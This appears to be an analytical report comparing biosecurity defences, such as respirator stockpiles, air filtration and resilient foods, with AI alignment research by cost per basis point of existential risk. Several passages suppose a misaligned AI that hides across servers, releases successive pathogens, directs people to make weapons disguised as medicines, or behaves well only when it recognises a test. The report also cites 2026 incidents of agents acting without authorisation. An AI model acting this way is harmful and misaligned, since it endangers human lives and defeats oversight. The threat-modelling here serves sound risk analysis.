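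For 8 billion people, the stock would cost $80 billion, or $4 billion a year. Maintaining it for a century would take five such purchases, costing $400 billion, compared with $250 billion for the health systems in the 2017 paper. Respirators would therefore reduce extinction risk more per dollar if they removed more than 1.6% of it, assuming the 1% figure for health systems is right.

A smaller stock would go to people whose work keeps others alive. Thirty million respirators for American power, water and food workers would cost $300 million, which a group of philanthropists could afford. Wiblin guesses that there are a billion such workers worldwide, and respirators for them would cost $10 billion. But if people were also fighting an AI, more of them might have to leave home than planners expect, for example to shut down data centres. Snyder-Beattie would rather have more than enough respirators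 for everyone than decide during the emergency who gets one.

The $80 billion pays for the respirators and nothing else. It leaves out:

- **Storage and delivery.** Someone has to bring the respirators to people's homes at a time when going outdoors may be deadly, unless governments hand them out beforehand.
- **Spare filters.** One set lasts about six months of continuous wear, so a longer emergency needs more.
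- **Fit.** The model he showed fits about 90% of faces without training, which would leave 33 million Americans needing another size or some help. Beards also break the seal.
- **Food.** The United States has about 18 months of it in the supply chain if people eat what farmers now feed to animals. Many European countries have closer to six months.
- **Other supplies.** Some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, so a country that protected only its own workers might still be unable to make medicines.

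### Evidence for respirators, filters and light

Most of the evidence for physical protection is about particles and air rather than how many people stay healthy. An elastomeric respirator filters out about 99% of particles. The model that Snyder-Beattie demonstrated has no valve, so it also filters the air that the wearer breathes out. If an infected person and a healthy one each wear one, 1% of 1% of particles get through, or one in 10,000. He believes this would stop even measles, the most contagious virus known.

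Those figures assume a good seal. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people wear masks that seal well and let in 1% of particles, while the other 10% wear theirs so badly that half the particles get in. On average, 5.9% of particles then get in, almost six times the intended amount. Most of those particles come through the badly worn masks, so a better fit would help much more than a better filter.

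Time spent without the respirator matters for the same reason. If each infected person would normally infect ten others, the outbreak shrinks only when that number falls below one. People would have to wear even a perfect respirator during more than nine-tenths of the contacts that would otherwise spread the disease. Families take respirators off to eat and sleep together, so the plan also needs clean buildings.

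COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, since disposable N95 masks existed and did not stop it. Snyder-Beattie's explanation is that the US national stockpile did not have enough masks even for essential workers, and that many people did not think the disease dangerous enough to take strict precautions. South Korea contained SARS, which Wiblin says was about ten times as deadly as COVID-19. Fear probably makes people more careful, but SARS was also easier to contain because patients mostly spread it once they were visibly ill. Health workers dislike elastomeric respirators because they look frightening, muffle speech and collect moisture. Snyder-Beattie had not worn one for a full working week, though his team planned to try.

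For indoor air, he proposes glycol vapours, which theatres use to make fog. The vapours dry out pathogens and damage their outer membranes. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found about a 10,000-fold reduction in airborne pathogens, which he calls close to a best case. In a real building, where fresh air keeps diluting the vapour, he expects about a 30-fold reduction. American industry already makes enough glycol for all industrial floor space and many homes. He considers glycol very safe but wants more research on breathing it for long periods.

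Germicidal light also works on every kind of pathogen, because the energy in ultraviolet light damages anything that small. It would be useful in hospitals, where patients cough out large amounts of virus. But the lamps are expensive and few buildings have them. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies, and does not think anyone could install the lamps everywhere within two years.

Filtration has the most convincing precedent. Laboratories keep mice without working immune systems alive in rooms with filtered air, plastic barriers and careful staff. A fan that pushes air in through a filter keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through cracks rather than in. Snyder-Beattie says that about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough for this, and that people might be able to make filters out of household insulation. Nobody has tested whether untrained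 families could do it, and they would lack the professional keepers the mice have and might have to go out for food.

### Where physical protection could fail

Pathogen-agnostic protection still depends partly on detection. People can wear respirators without knowing what the pathogen is, but they have to know that it exists. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified it in the 1980s, and an airborne infection that took years to cause symptoms could reach nearly everyone before the first warning. Clean air in ordinary buildings is an exception because it works continuously and needs no warning.

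Some pathogens might also persist in soil, plants and animals. Among these, Snyder-Beattie worries most about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has made mirror bacteria and that scientists called for a moratorium on the research in 2024. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would cause a catastrophe at more than 10% but not more than 80%. He thinks people might survive if they breathed in 100 times fewer of the bacteria, but outdoor concentrations could be too high for that reduction to be enough. Homes would then need filtered air around the clock, and the emergency might never end.

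Respirators would not save people if an attack on crops left them without food. Snyder-Beattie's team asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at the worst point in the harvest cycle and that none could ever grow again. The researcher found that the United States could still feed its population for 500 years on bacteria grown with natural gas, a process that companies already use to make fish food. This would take about 15% of the country's gas, 6% of its electricity and about $500 billion of new factories. The factories would cost about 150 times as much as the American respirator stock, and poorer countries have neither the gas nor the 18 months of food they would need during construction.

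A misaligned AI would be harder to defend against than the attackers the plan handles best. Snyder-Beattie assumes that once an attack has begun, governments will find the attackers and stop them. He accepts that this assumption is less safe if the attacker is an AI hidden on many servers. Such an AI could release one pathogen after another, and it might also use cyberattacks, armed drones or other methods that need no pathogen. Respirators would work equally well against each new pathogen, but filters, food and people's patience would have to last much longer. Someone who thinks 50% is right for terrorists should therefore use a lower figure for AI.

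### Will AI help the defence more?

Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, argue that governments should rely less on stopping dangerous designs and more on responding to them. They want AI models that can design treatments on demand and factories that can switch to making those treatments within days. As evidence that prevention will fail, they cite their test of three AI tools that might be used to filter out dangerous proteins. Each tool missed between four and six of 13 known cases in which a viral protein attaches to a human cell.

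The test covered only thirteen cases, but the result is a good reason not to depend on such filters alone. It is also a problem for Feldman and Feldman's proposal, because a model that misjudges how familiar viruses attach to cells may also misjudge how a new drug would attach to a virus. Drug designers are in a better position, though, because they can make a few dozen candidates and test them in a laboratory, while a filter has to judge every design it is given.

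AI is already useful for the first step, designing candidate molecules. Chan and colleagues report that one system designed proteins that bind to chosen targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. They also report that 97% of the antimicrobial molecules designed by another system were active in experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend giving trusted defenders early access to the best models and using AI to watch for outbreaks. Trials and manufacturing would still be slow, though.

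Snyder-Beattie expects AI to help attackers sooner than defenders because it speeds up work with information more than manufacturing. A pathogen copies itself, while defenders have to manufacture every mask and filter. Even if the most capable AI is on humanity's side, a weaker one might do damage before the factories are ready. A stockpile removes this disadvantage because the equipment has already been made.

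If a misaligned AI attacked, people relying on AI for medicines would also have to decide which other AI systems to trust. Snyder-Beattie imagines an AI that directs people to make supposed countermeasures that are really more weapons. AI-designed medicines are worth less in this scenario, when humanity would need them most, because checking a new drug takes a trial, whereas people can check a respirator with a simple test of its seal.

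### Funding in 2026

Most public money goes to defences that depend on knowing the pathogen. Nabi puts US spending on pandemic preparedness in the 2024 fiscal year at about $20 billion, mainly for vaccines, clinical trials and disease surveillance. He argues that this crowds out work on deliberate attacks, such as monitoring DNA orders. He does not show that cutting preparedness spending would increase work on attacks, and some purchases serve both purposes. Respirators for every American would have cost about a sixth of the $20 billion.

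The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) paid for research behind the respirator that Snyder-Beattie demonstrated. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting BARDA's budget by $361 million, or about 36%, and halving that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected both cuts and gave BARDA slightly more than before, but the health secretary withdrew $500 million from its mRNA vaccine work. The government centre that tests AI models for biological risks faced a proposed cut of 35%. Experts at Johns Hopkins had recommended spending at least $8 million to $10 million a year on such work, less than a thousandth of the preparedness budget.

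*AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026) called for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics, medical countermeasures, tracing the source of an attack, safeguards on models, and DNA screening that adapts to new threats. The commission is a private body of former senior policymakers, so its recommendations commit no money. The list does not include respirators or air filters because it covers only uses of AI.

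Private funding is smaller but more concentrated on the worst cases. By August 2025 Open Philanthropy had given hundreds of millions of dollars to biosecurity and planned to give hundreds of millions more. It was setting up a non-profit to produce respirators, but the non-profit still had only an interim chief executive. Snyder-Beattie knew of one large government order for respirators, from the US Department of Defense. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked full-time on surviving the worst biological catastrophes, and he knew of nobody working full-time on making ordinary homes safe.

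## What figures exist for alignment research?

Published figures for reducing existential risk through work on AI range from about $10 million to more than $1 trillion per basis point. None of them is a measurement. Some are the most a funder would pay, and others come from models whose authors guessed how much risk a researcher removes, or assumed it to calculate how much a country should spend.

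### What donors would pay

In November 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked how much donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given budget, should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). He was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was solid, and leaned towards funding urgent ones at $300 million. At $1 billion he leaned slightly against funding the work immediately, but thought it deserved research and seed money. At well over $10 billion he was against it. The question covered existential risk from every source, so his figures are not specific to alignment research.

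Zhang started from a project that people had recently come to think worth funding and worked out the price of risk reduction that their change of mind implied. He then adjusted for his own optimism about the project and for the money he expected donors to have later. A friend of his got slightly lower numbers by dividing all the money available by all the risk remaining, with an allowance for diminishing returns. Dividing $50 billion, one estimate of the movement's funds at the time, by Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk this century gives $30 million per basis point before the allowance. If the donors' fortunes doubled, this figure would double, even though researchers would be no better or worse at reducing risk.

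One respondent showed how easy it is to produce a plausible figure without any evidence about a project. He took another person's view that grants to reduce long-term risks do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health, and assumed that $4,250 spent on global health does as much good as saving a child's life. He multiplied $4,250 by the 800,000 lives in a basis point, then divided by 10 to 100. The result is $34 million to $340 million per basis point, which is similar to Zhang's range, but the respondent called this the wrong method.

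Somebody spending on behalf of the whole world would accept much higher prices. Another respondent gave a formula for this:

willingness to pay for a basis point = 0.0001 × N × X / d

N is the population, X is the value of a life-year, and d is the discount rate. With 10 billion people, $10,000 per life-year and a discount rate of 3%, a basis point is worth $333 billion, over 3,000 times Zhang's $100 million. With a discount rate of 0.01%, it is worth $100 trillion. Open Philanthropy's floor of $20 billion lies between the donors' figures and the planner's.

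In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his numbers were off the cuff and "very not robust". He thought there were more arguments for a higher figure than for a lower one, and he worried that people would base large decisions on his guesses and then on each other's. His worry was reasonable, because a charity evaluator later collected the answers to his question along with a few others and found a median of about $1 billion per basis point. It quoted his warning but still proposed the median as a tentative standard for recommending charities.

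In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated a different kind of threshold, the effectiveness a project needs to beat a given alternative. Its model counts everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years and compares twelve hypothetical projects, each costing $100 million, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets. To do ten times as much good as the bed nets, a project would have to reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or one basis point per $670 million.

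That threshold depends on whose lives the funder counts. The model's results imply that a catastrophe would destroy about 1.2 trillion life-years, three times as many as people now alive have left. A funder who counts only present people would need a project that removes nearly 5 basis points of risk per billion dollars, or one basis point for roughly every $200 million.

The twelve projects are combinations of assumptions, and their expected effects range from 0.2 to 567 basis points per billion dollars. Rethink Priorities calls the three most effective implausible. The scenarios are more useful for showing how much a chance of doing harm matters. For example, a project might have a 90% chance of having some effect, and remove 0.5 to 5 basis points per billion if it went well. If the effect is good 90% of the time, the project removes 1.6 basis points in expectation and passes the threshold,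 but at 55% it removes only 0.8 and fails. Alignment research could backfire if, for instance, it helped developers build more capable systems sooner. In the version of the model for a funder even slightly averse to making no difference or making things worse, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring is worse than doing nothing.

### A model of what a researcher achieves

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) contains one of the few explicit calculations of what alignment research achieves. It compares two ways of protecting humanity's future: research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and preparation to produce "resilient foods" if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well as people, and resilient foods include mushrooms and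 bacteria grown on natural gas.

They adapted the AI half from unpublished work by a group called the Oxford Prioritisation Project and by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, who were both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its inputs are:

| Input | 5th to 95th percentile | Average | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk over 100 years | 2.3%–38% | 16% | Published opinions, with Martin Rees's 50% as an upper bound |
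| Share of that risk due to AI | 6.4%–58% | 26% | Views of researchers who study existential risk |
| Risk from AI, estimated directly | 0.8%–20% | 8% | Published opinion |
| Safety researchers at work by the time dangerous systems exist | 90–1,000 | 500 | Judgement |
| Share of AI catastrophes that doubling all safety work would avert | 0.1%–10% | 3% | Judgement |
| Researchers the field eventually gains for each one added now | 0.75–5 | 2.3 | Judgement |
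| Cost of a researcher for a whole career | $3 million–$10 million | $6 million | Judgement |

The calculation has four steps, which the averages illustrate:

1. Multiplying total risk by AI's share gives 4.2%. The model gives this two-thirds of the weight and the direct estimate of 8% one-third, for an AI risk of about 5.4%.
2. If 500 extra researchers would avert 3% of AI catastrophes, each averts 0.006% on average. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that every doubling of the work averts the same share, so the first newcomer does about 1.4 times as much as the average one, or 0.0087%.
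3. That newcomer draws others into the field, which multiplies the effect by 2.3, to 0.02%.
4. Removing 0.02% of a 5.4% risk is worth about 0.11 basis points. At $6 million per career, a basis point costs about $55 million.

The model draws inputs at random from the ranges many thousands of times (a Monte Carlo method). Its published results convert to between $10 million and $5 billion per basis point, with a midpoint of about $220 million. The averages are more favourable than the midpoint because a few very optimistic combinations of inputs raise them.

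Only the size of the AI risk is based on published opinions. The most important number for estimating what the research achieves is the 3%, whose range alone spans a factor of 100. The third step is also biased, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts the work of later recruits but not their pay. If each recruit also cost $6 million, the $55 million would become about $130 million.

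The same model gives a cost of $16 to $12,000 per life saved, assuming a catastrophe would kill 9 billion people. Denkenberger and colleagues compare this with $900 to $7,000 for global health charities and conclude that AI safety is generally the cheaper way to save people now alive. This conclusion is weak because the two ranges overlap so much, especially since the charities' range is based on evidence from actual programmes.

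### Comparing AI research with emergency food

Denkenberger and colleagues ran the comparison twice. In one version, the food inputs came partly from a survey of researchers on catastrophic risk, and in the other they came from co-author Anders Sandberg.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version: chance that food beats AI safety | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 98% | 99% |
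| Average over the whole programme | 92% | 97% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

The food programme would be 100 to 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety research at the start, and still four to six times as cost-effective at its 100-millionth dollar.

Most of this advantage comes from the food programme's high estimated effectiveness. On the survey version's averages, a full-scale nuclear war has a 0.6% chance each year and would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential. The preparations would prevent 30% of that loss and stay useful for 20 years. Multiplying these figures gives a 1.5 percentage point reduction in the expected loss, or 150 basis points for about $100 million. That is beyond the top of the range that Rethink Priorities considered implausible for any project. Another researcher's rough estimate put pilot projects for the same foods at about $260 million per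 basis point, close to the model's midpoint for AI research. If that estimate is more accurate, the advantage over AI research disappears.

The survey is weak evidence. Denkenberger and colleagues sent it to 32 researchers and eight replied, two of whom had co-written the paper. Four of the respondents belonged to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that works on these foods and could benefit from the result.

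Three experts assessed *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research with numerical ratings. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65, and Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgements, gave it 80. Their reports and the authors' reply accompany the preprint.

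Bates objected most to using AI safety as the comparison. Even a mediocre food programme will look excellent beside AI research if the case for that research is poor, and a ratio cannot show whether the food programme is good or the research is bad. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing. The authors replied that they chose AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they had hoped to attract new money for food without taking any from AI. They would have used Open Philanthropy's floor instead if it had been available when they published.

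He also criticised them for not discounting future costs or benefits, and called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could remove about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The authors accepted that their cost was probably too low and said they had since raised it. Bates pointed out that Sandberg's version amounts to a survey of one person. The authors answered that Sandberg had not seen the other version's inputs, but conceded that people in such a small field may all start from the same few early estimates.

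Hanea asked whether the two halves of the model were independent. They probably aren't, since AI could end up in the command systems for nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war could destroy the factories that make AI chips. The authors agreed and said they had left such links out for simplicity.

Janzwood warned that a policymaker could mistake the 84% for something observed in trials. The 84% is the share of random draws in which food came out ahead, given the ranges that Denkenberger and colleagues chose, and it doesn't account for those ranges being wrong. They say in the paper that this kind of uncertainty greatly reduces their overall confidence.

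### Counting years of research

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, commissioned models that don't require an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", the research equivalent of QALYs in health. A year of work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the topic more relevant. The study covers a prize competition, a social event and a workshop, all meant to interest machine-learning professionals in safety. In its tentative results, these programmes were more cost-effective than the baseline programmes.

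A companion study, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, covers a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university student group and research stipends. One reader who ran the code could not find the source of a tenfold factor in the results. The results also depend on weights chosen for ability and relevance, and an error in those weights can easily matter more than the difference between two programmes. The Center for AI Safety presented the models as a starting point for discussion and did not fully endorse the numbers.

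Research years are a sensible unit for comparing two ways of recruiting researchers, because the unknown value of a year's research mostly cancels out, but it does not cancel out when recruitment is compared with a stockpile of respirators. Suppose a new researcher contributes ten quality-adjusted years, and that Denkenberger and colleagues are right about the 0.11 basis points. A research year then removes about a hundredth of a basis point, and a programme that produces one for $100,000 pays about $9 million per basis point. But if the 3% in their model should have been 0.1%, the same programme pays about $280 million per basis point, and careful work on recruitment does not narrow that gap.

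Rethink Priorities (2023) built a broader cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Like the food paper, it uses a Monte Carlo method. Its AI options include a "megaproject" on misalignment, and a reader's comment on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* discusses the model's estimates of the chances that this project fails or backfires. Even for fairly simple short-term projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, so a funder who uses the average is relying on the inputs that are hardest to check.

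Rethink Priorities described the tool as inadequate for definitive comparisons. Its *Causes and uncertainty* explains that people who have little confidence in any particular scenario for the future cannot have much confidence in any particular estimate of the value of reducing existential risk. The organisation has since produced a model that rates whole funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support. This suits the many donors who give through funds, but someone still has to estimate what each project achieves.

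### An optimal budget

Jones asks how much a country should spend on reducing existential risk from AI if it cares only about its present citizens. Spending more leaves people less to consume now but makes it likelier that they survive to enjoy later years. The best budget is the one at which another dollar would do equal good either way, and it satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of national output spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains at that level of spending. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is 0.01, δ is 1% and v is 180 (about $10 million divided by $56,000), the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of its output.

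Jones has no data for the 0.01 and writes only that an effect at least this large "seems plausible". In the full model he replaces η with ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's worth of output would eliminate, and draws it uniformly from between 0 and 0.99 in ten million simulations. The best budget in his baseline is 15.8% of output every year for a decade. Across the simulations it averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of them because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective.

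The size of the optimal budget doesn't show how effective the spending is. When Jones lowers ξ from 0.5 to 0.2, the optimal budget falls from 15.8% to 7.2% because the money does less good. When he raises ξ to 0.8, the budget also falls, to 12.5%, because less money is enough.

The baseline assumes a very poor return. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American output at more than $310 billion a year, so a full year's output is about $31 trillion. In the baseline, spending that much removes 25 basis points of risk, at $1.2 trillion each. This is over 20,000 times the $55 million from the food paper's averages. Both figures follow from untested assumptions about effectiveness, so neither is evidence against the other.

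The budgets also look too large by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. In the March 2025 draft, Jones apparently measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. With that corrected, even the first dollar spent would return only about 40 cents in the baseline. It would return slightly more than a dollar in a variant where Jones gives some weight to future generations, which triples the value of survival.

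This does not refute the general argument that a 1% risk of death justifies large spending if the spending works. Jones told Gilson that he could not say exactly how much should be spent, only that it was far more than is spent now. But that conclusion depends on an estimate of how effective the spending would be, which his model cannot provide.

### What can be measured

No experiment could measure how much existential risk a dollar of alignment research removes, because there is only one world to observe and no AI catastrophe has happened in it. Suppose researchers could observe many worlds, and a programme lowered the risk from AI by one basis point, from 5% to 4.99%. They would need about 75 million worlds with the programme and 75 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

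Researchers can measure earlier steps between the money and the risk:

| Step | What people can measure | What they still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Money pays for research | Researchers hired and years worked | What those people would have done otherwise |
| Research produces a method | How often a test system misbehaves with and without the method, or how often an overseer catches it | Whether the method works on more capable systems |
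| Developers adopt the method | Which developers use it, and what it costs them | Whether the least careful developer will use it |
| Adoption lowers the risk | Nothing directly | How far less misbehaviour in tests means a lower chance of catastrophe |

If a method reduces misbehaviour from 10% of test runs to 1%, it would be a mistake to put R at 90%. A widely used system might run a million times a day, and at the 1% rate it would still fail 10,000 times, any of which might matter if the system were capable enough. The system might also have behaved well only because it recognised the test. On the other hand, if the method gave developers enough warning to withdraw a dangerous system, it could prevent more than 90% of catastrophes. The test result is good evidence that the method has some effect, but converting it into basis points requires a separate judgement about how catastrophes happen.

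The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation are a reason to raise the estimated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Doubling the 5.4% in the food paper's model would halve the cost of a basis point, to about $28 million, without any improvement in the research. Evidence for revising the 3% is harder to get. A new alignment method that worked in tests would be a reason to raise it, but only if extra funding would produce more such methods, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes alignment as an open problem.

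The number of researchers is much easier to update. Denkenberger and colleagues expected about 500 by the time dangerous systems exist, when they estimated spending on AGI safety at about $10 million a year. If the true number is 5,000 and doubling the work still averts 3% of catastrophes, each new researcher achieves a tenth as much and a basis point costs $550 million. The cost would also rise if dangerous AI arrived early, because new researchers would have little time to recruit and train others. Without any later recruits, the original $55 million becomes about $130 million.

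## How do the two compare in the same unit?

The 2017 health-system programme costs at least $125 billion for each basis point of existential risk it removes, while donors who fund work of this kind hope to pay $1 billion or less. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an estimate of what a programme achieves and the second is only a limit on what donors will pay. A fair comparison would be between what the same sum would do in each field. The result depends mostly on how often a misaligned AI would need a pandemic and how much risk alignment research removes, and nobody has measured either.

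### Dollars per basis point

A basis point counts probability and not lives, so L drops out of the 2017 formula:

cost per basis point = C / (N × R × 10,000)

At the top of the survey range, N is 2% and R is 1%, so the programme lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 2 basis points. At a cost of $250 billion, that is $125 billion per basis point.

A basis point represents 800,000 lives, so multiplying an estimate in dollars per life by 800,000 gives dollars per basis point. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, gives the same estimate for AI safety research as the food paper, $16 to $12,000 per life, which comes to about $13 million to $10 billion per basis point.

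| Source | Type of figure | Arithmetic | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Model 1 (survey) | Effect estimate | $250 billion ÷ 0.05 to 2 basis points | $125 billion–$5 trillion |
| Model 2 (laboratories) | Effect estimate | $250 billion ÷ 0.00016 to 0.008 | $31 trillion–$1,560 trillion |
| Model 3 (power law) | Effect estimate | $250 billion ÷ 0.005 to 0.014 | $18 trillion–$50 trillion |
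| Shulman and Thornley, mixed package | Effect estimate | $400 billion ÷ 10 to 50 | $8 billion–$40 billion |
| Open Philanthropy, faster medical response | Floor | $200 trillion ÷ 10,000 | $20 billion |
| Jones, baseline for AI risk | Effect estimate | $31 trillion ÷ 25 | $1.2 trillion |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, AI safety research | Effect estimate | $16 to $12,000 × 800,000 lives | $13 million–$10 billion |
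| Rethink Priorities, ten times as good as bed nets | Threshold | $1 billion ÷ 1.5 | $670 million |
| Donors' stated limits | Threshold | None needed | $100 million–$1 billion |

The highest figure in the table is over 100 million times the lowest. Even the effect estimates are not all directly comparable, because Shulman and Thornley's package reduces the risk of catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Humanity might recover from many of those, so reducing existential risk by a basis point would cost more than their figures suggest.

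Their figure of $40 billion per basis point is also an average over very different measures. They list $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Suppose, for illustration, that the package removes 10 basis points of risk and cuts the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war by the same proportion. Using the same estimates by Toby Ord that they use (10%, 3% and 5% over a century), the AI measures would remove 5.6 basis points at $1.8 billion each, and the biosecurity measures would remove 1.7 at $180 billion each. Nothing in their chapter supports the assumption of equal proportional cuts, but the example shows that the cost per basis point could differ a hundredfold between measures.

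### Why the gap is misleading

The 2017 programme's best figure is 125 to 1,250 times the donors' limits. Alignment research would be about a thousand times better only if it delivered basis points at the price donors hope to pay. The limits are not evidence that it does, and a biosecurity project would have to meet them too.

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, distinguishes what something is worth from what a buyer should pay for it. Good headphones might be worth $6,000 to someone who works much better with them, but that person shouldn't pay that much when an excellent pair costs less than $500. Similarly, a donor may value a basis point at billions of dollars and still refuse to pay more than $100 million, because other projects seem cheaper.

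The essay also proposes an upper limit of about $3 billion per basis point. This figure comes from a scenario in which humanity employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and completely removes a risk that would otherwise be certain to destroy it. The essay argues that if a project costs more than this per basis point, something is probably very inefficient. By this standard, nobody should fund the 2017 programme for its effect on existential risk. But the limit assumes that the risk starts at 100%. If the same effort removed a risk of 2%, each basis point would cost fifty times as much, or $150 billion, which is more than the 2017 programme's best figure. A high cost per basis point can therefore reflect a small risk, even when the work is efficient.

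Comparing effect estimates with each other does not settle the matter either. The 2017 programme's best figure is 12 to 10,000 times as expensive as Denkenberger and colleagues' range for AI safety research, but about a tenth of the cost in Jones's baseline. Denkenberger and colleagues say the 2017 estimate is much less favourable than their own and that the researchers who made it "were being very conservative".

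### The misaligned-AI case

Biosecurity lowers the existential risk from a misaligned AI by p × b × r. Here p is the probability that such an AI attempts to destroy or disempower humanity, b is the share of those attempts that would fail without a pandemic, and r is the share of pandemics that defences stop.

The inputs that follow are illustrative. A p of 10% matches Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI over the next century. According to Shulman and Thornley, he reached it by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. No published estimate supports any value of b, and r is a guess. If b is 5% and r is 10%,

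10% × 5% × 10% = 0.05%, or 5 basis points.

A $250 billion programme then costs $50 billion per basis point. The table also shows the cost for other values of b and for an $80 billion stock of respirators for everyone in the world, with r still at 10%.

| b | Basis points removed | $250 billion programme | $80 billion respirator stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | $500 billion each | $160 billion each |
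| 5% | 5 | $50 billion each | $16 billion each |
| 50% | 50 | $5 billion each | $1.6 billion each |

The respirator figures hold only if all the danger from AI falls within the 20 years that a stock lasts. If the danger were spread evenly over a century, one stock would cover only a fifth of it, and each basis point would cost five times as much. The $80 billion also covers only the respirators themselves. But respirators should work better than health systems against a pathogen designed to defeat medicine, so using the same r for both programmes probably undervalues the respirators.

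If health systems work no better against an AI than the 2017 paper assumed they would against human designers, r is 1% and their cost per basis point rises tenfold. If b is 5%, they would remove half a basis point of risk, at $500 billion per basis point.

### The same money spent on alignment

Alignment research that removes a share a of the AI risk lowers existential risk by p × a. It matches biosecurity when

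a = b × r.

With b at 5% and r at 10%, a is 0.5%. Alignment research costing $250 billion would therefore have to lower p from 10% to 9.95% to do as much good against AI as the health systems. It would have to lower p to 9.5% if b is 50%, but only to 9.995% if b is 0.5%. The value of p cancels out of this comparison.

The required cut is small because alignment research lowers p for every route of attack. If p is 10%, the risk is 1,000 basis points. If b is 5%, only 50 of those come from an AI that needs a pandemic, so perfect defences against disease could remove at most 50, while perfect alignment would remove all 1,000.

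Whether $250 billion of alignment research would remove even 0.5% of the risk is uncertain. Denkenberger and colleagues assessed AI safety research at the point where the field had spent about $3 billion. In their food paper, they guessed that doubling the work would avert 3% of AI catastrophes, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. Adding $250 billion to $3 billion doubles the total about 6.4 times. If every doubling removes the same share of whatever risk is left, the result is:

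| Share of AI risk removed by each doubling | Share removed by $250 billion | Basis points, if p is 10% | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.64% | 6.4 | $39 billion |
| 3% | 18% | 177 | $1.4 billion |
| 10% | 49% | 490 | $510 million |

If b is 5%, even the most pessimistic row is slightly more cost-effective than the health systems. If b is 50%, the health systems are more cost-effective unless each doubling removes at least 0.8% of the risk. These estimates apply the model to far more spending than it was built for. The field might not find enough capable researchers to use $250 billion, and more money would not help much if progress depended on a few ideas that nobody has had yet.

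### The rest of biosecurity's benefit

Health systems and respirators also protect people from pandemics not caused by misaligned AI. To count this benefit, the example needs an estimate of how well these measures work against human attackers. An AI would probably be harder to stop than a person, so if r is 10% for an AI, the figure for people should be at least 10%, which is inconsistent with the 2017 paper's 1%.

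For the $250 billion programme, the 2008 survey's risks and the World Bank's 20% for natural outbreaks give:

| Cause of the pandemic | Existential risk this century | Share removed | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | 10% | 5 |
| People, by attack or accident | 2% | 10% | 20 |
| Nature | 0.05% | 20% | 1 |
| Total | | | 26 |

Each basis point now costs $9.6 billion instead of $50 billion, and pandemics caused by people account for more than three-quarters of the benefit. The estimate also depends much less on b. As b rises from 0.5% to 50%, the cost per basis point falls from about $12 billion to $3.5 billion, so it changes by a factor of a little over three instead of a hundred.

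However, the improvement depends on the survey's 2%. With the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pandemics, people account for only 0.1 basis points and the programme costs about $41 billion per basis point. With the 2017 paper's 1% for people and the same 1% for an AI, the total is 3.5 basis points and the cost is $71 billion per basis point.

Basis points leave out smaller pandemics. If pandemics like COVID-19 kill 10 million people each and happen once a century, preventing a fifth of them saves 2 million lives per century on average. For someone who counts only people now alive, this is worth at most another 2.5 basis points (2 million ÷ 800,000).

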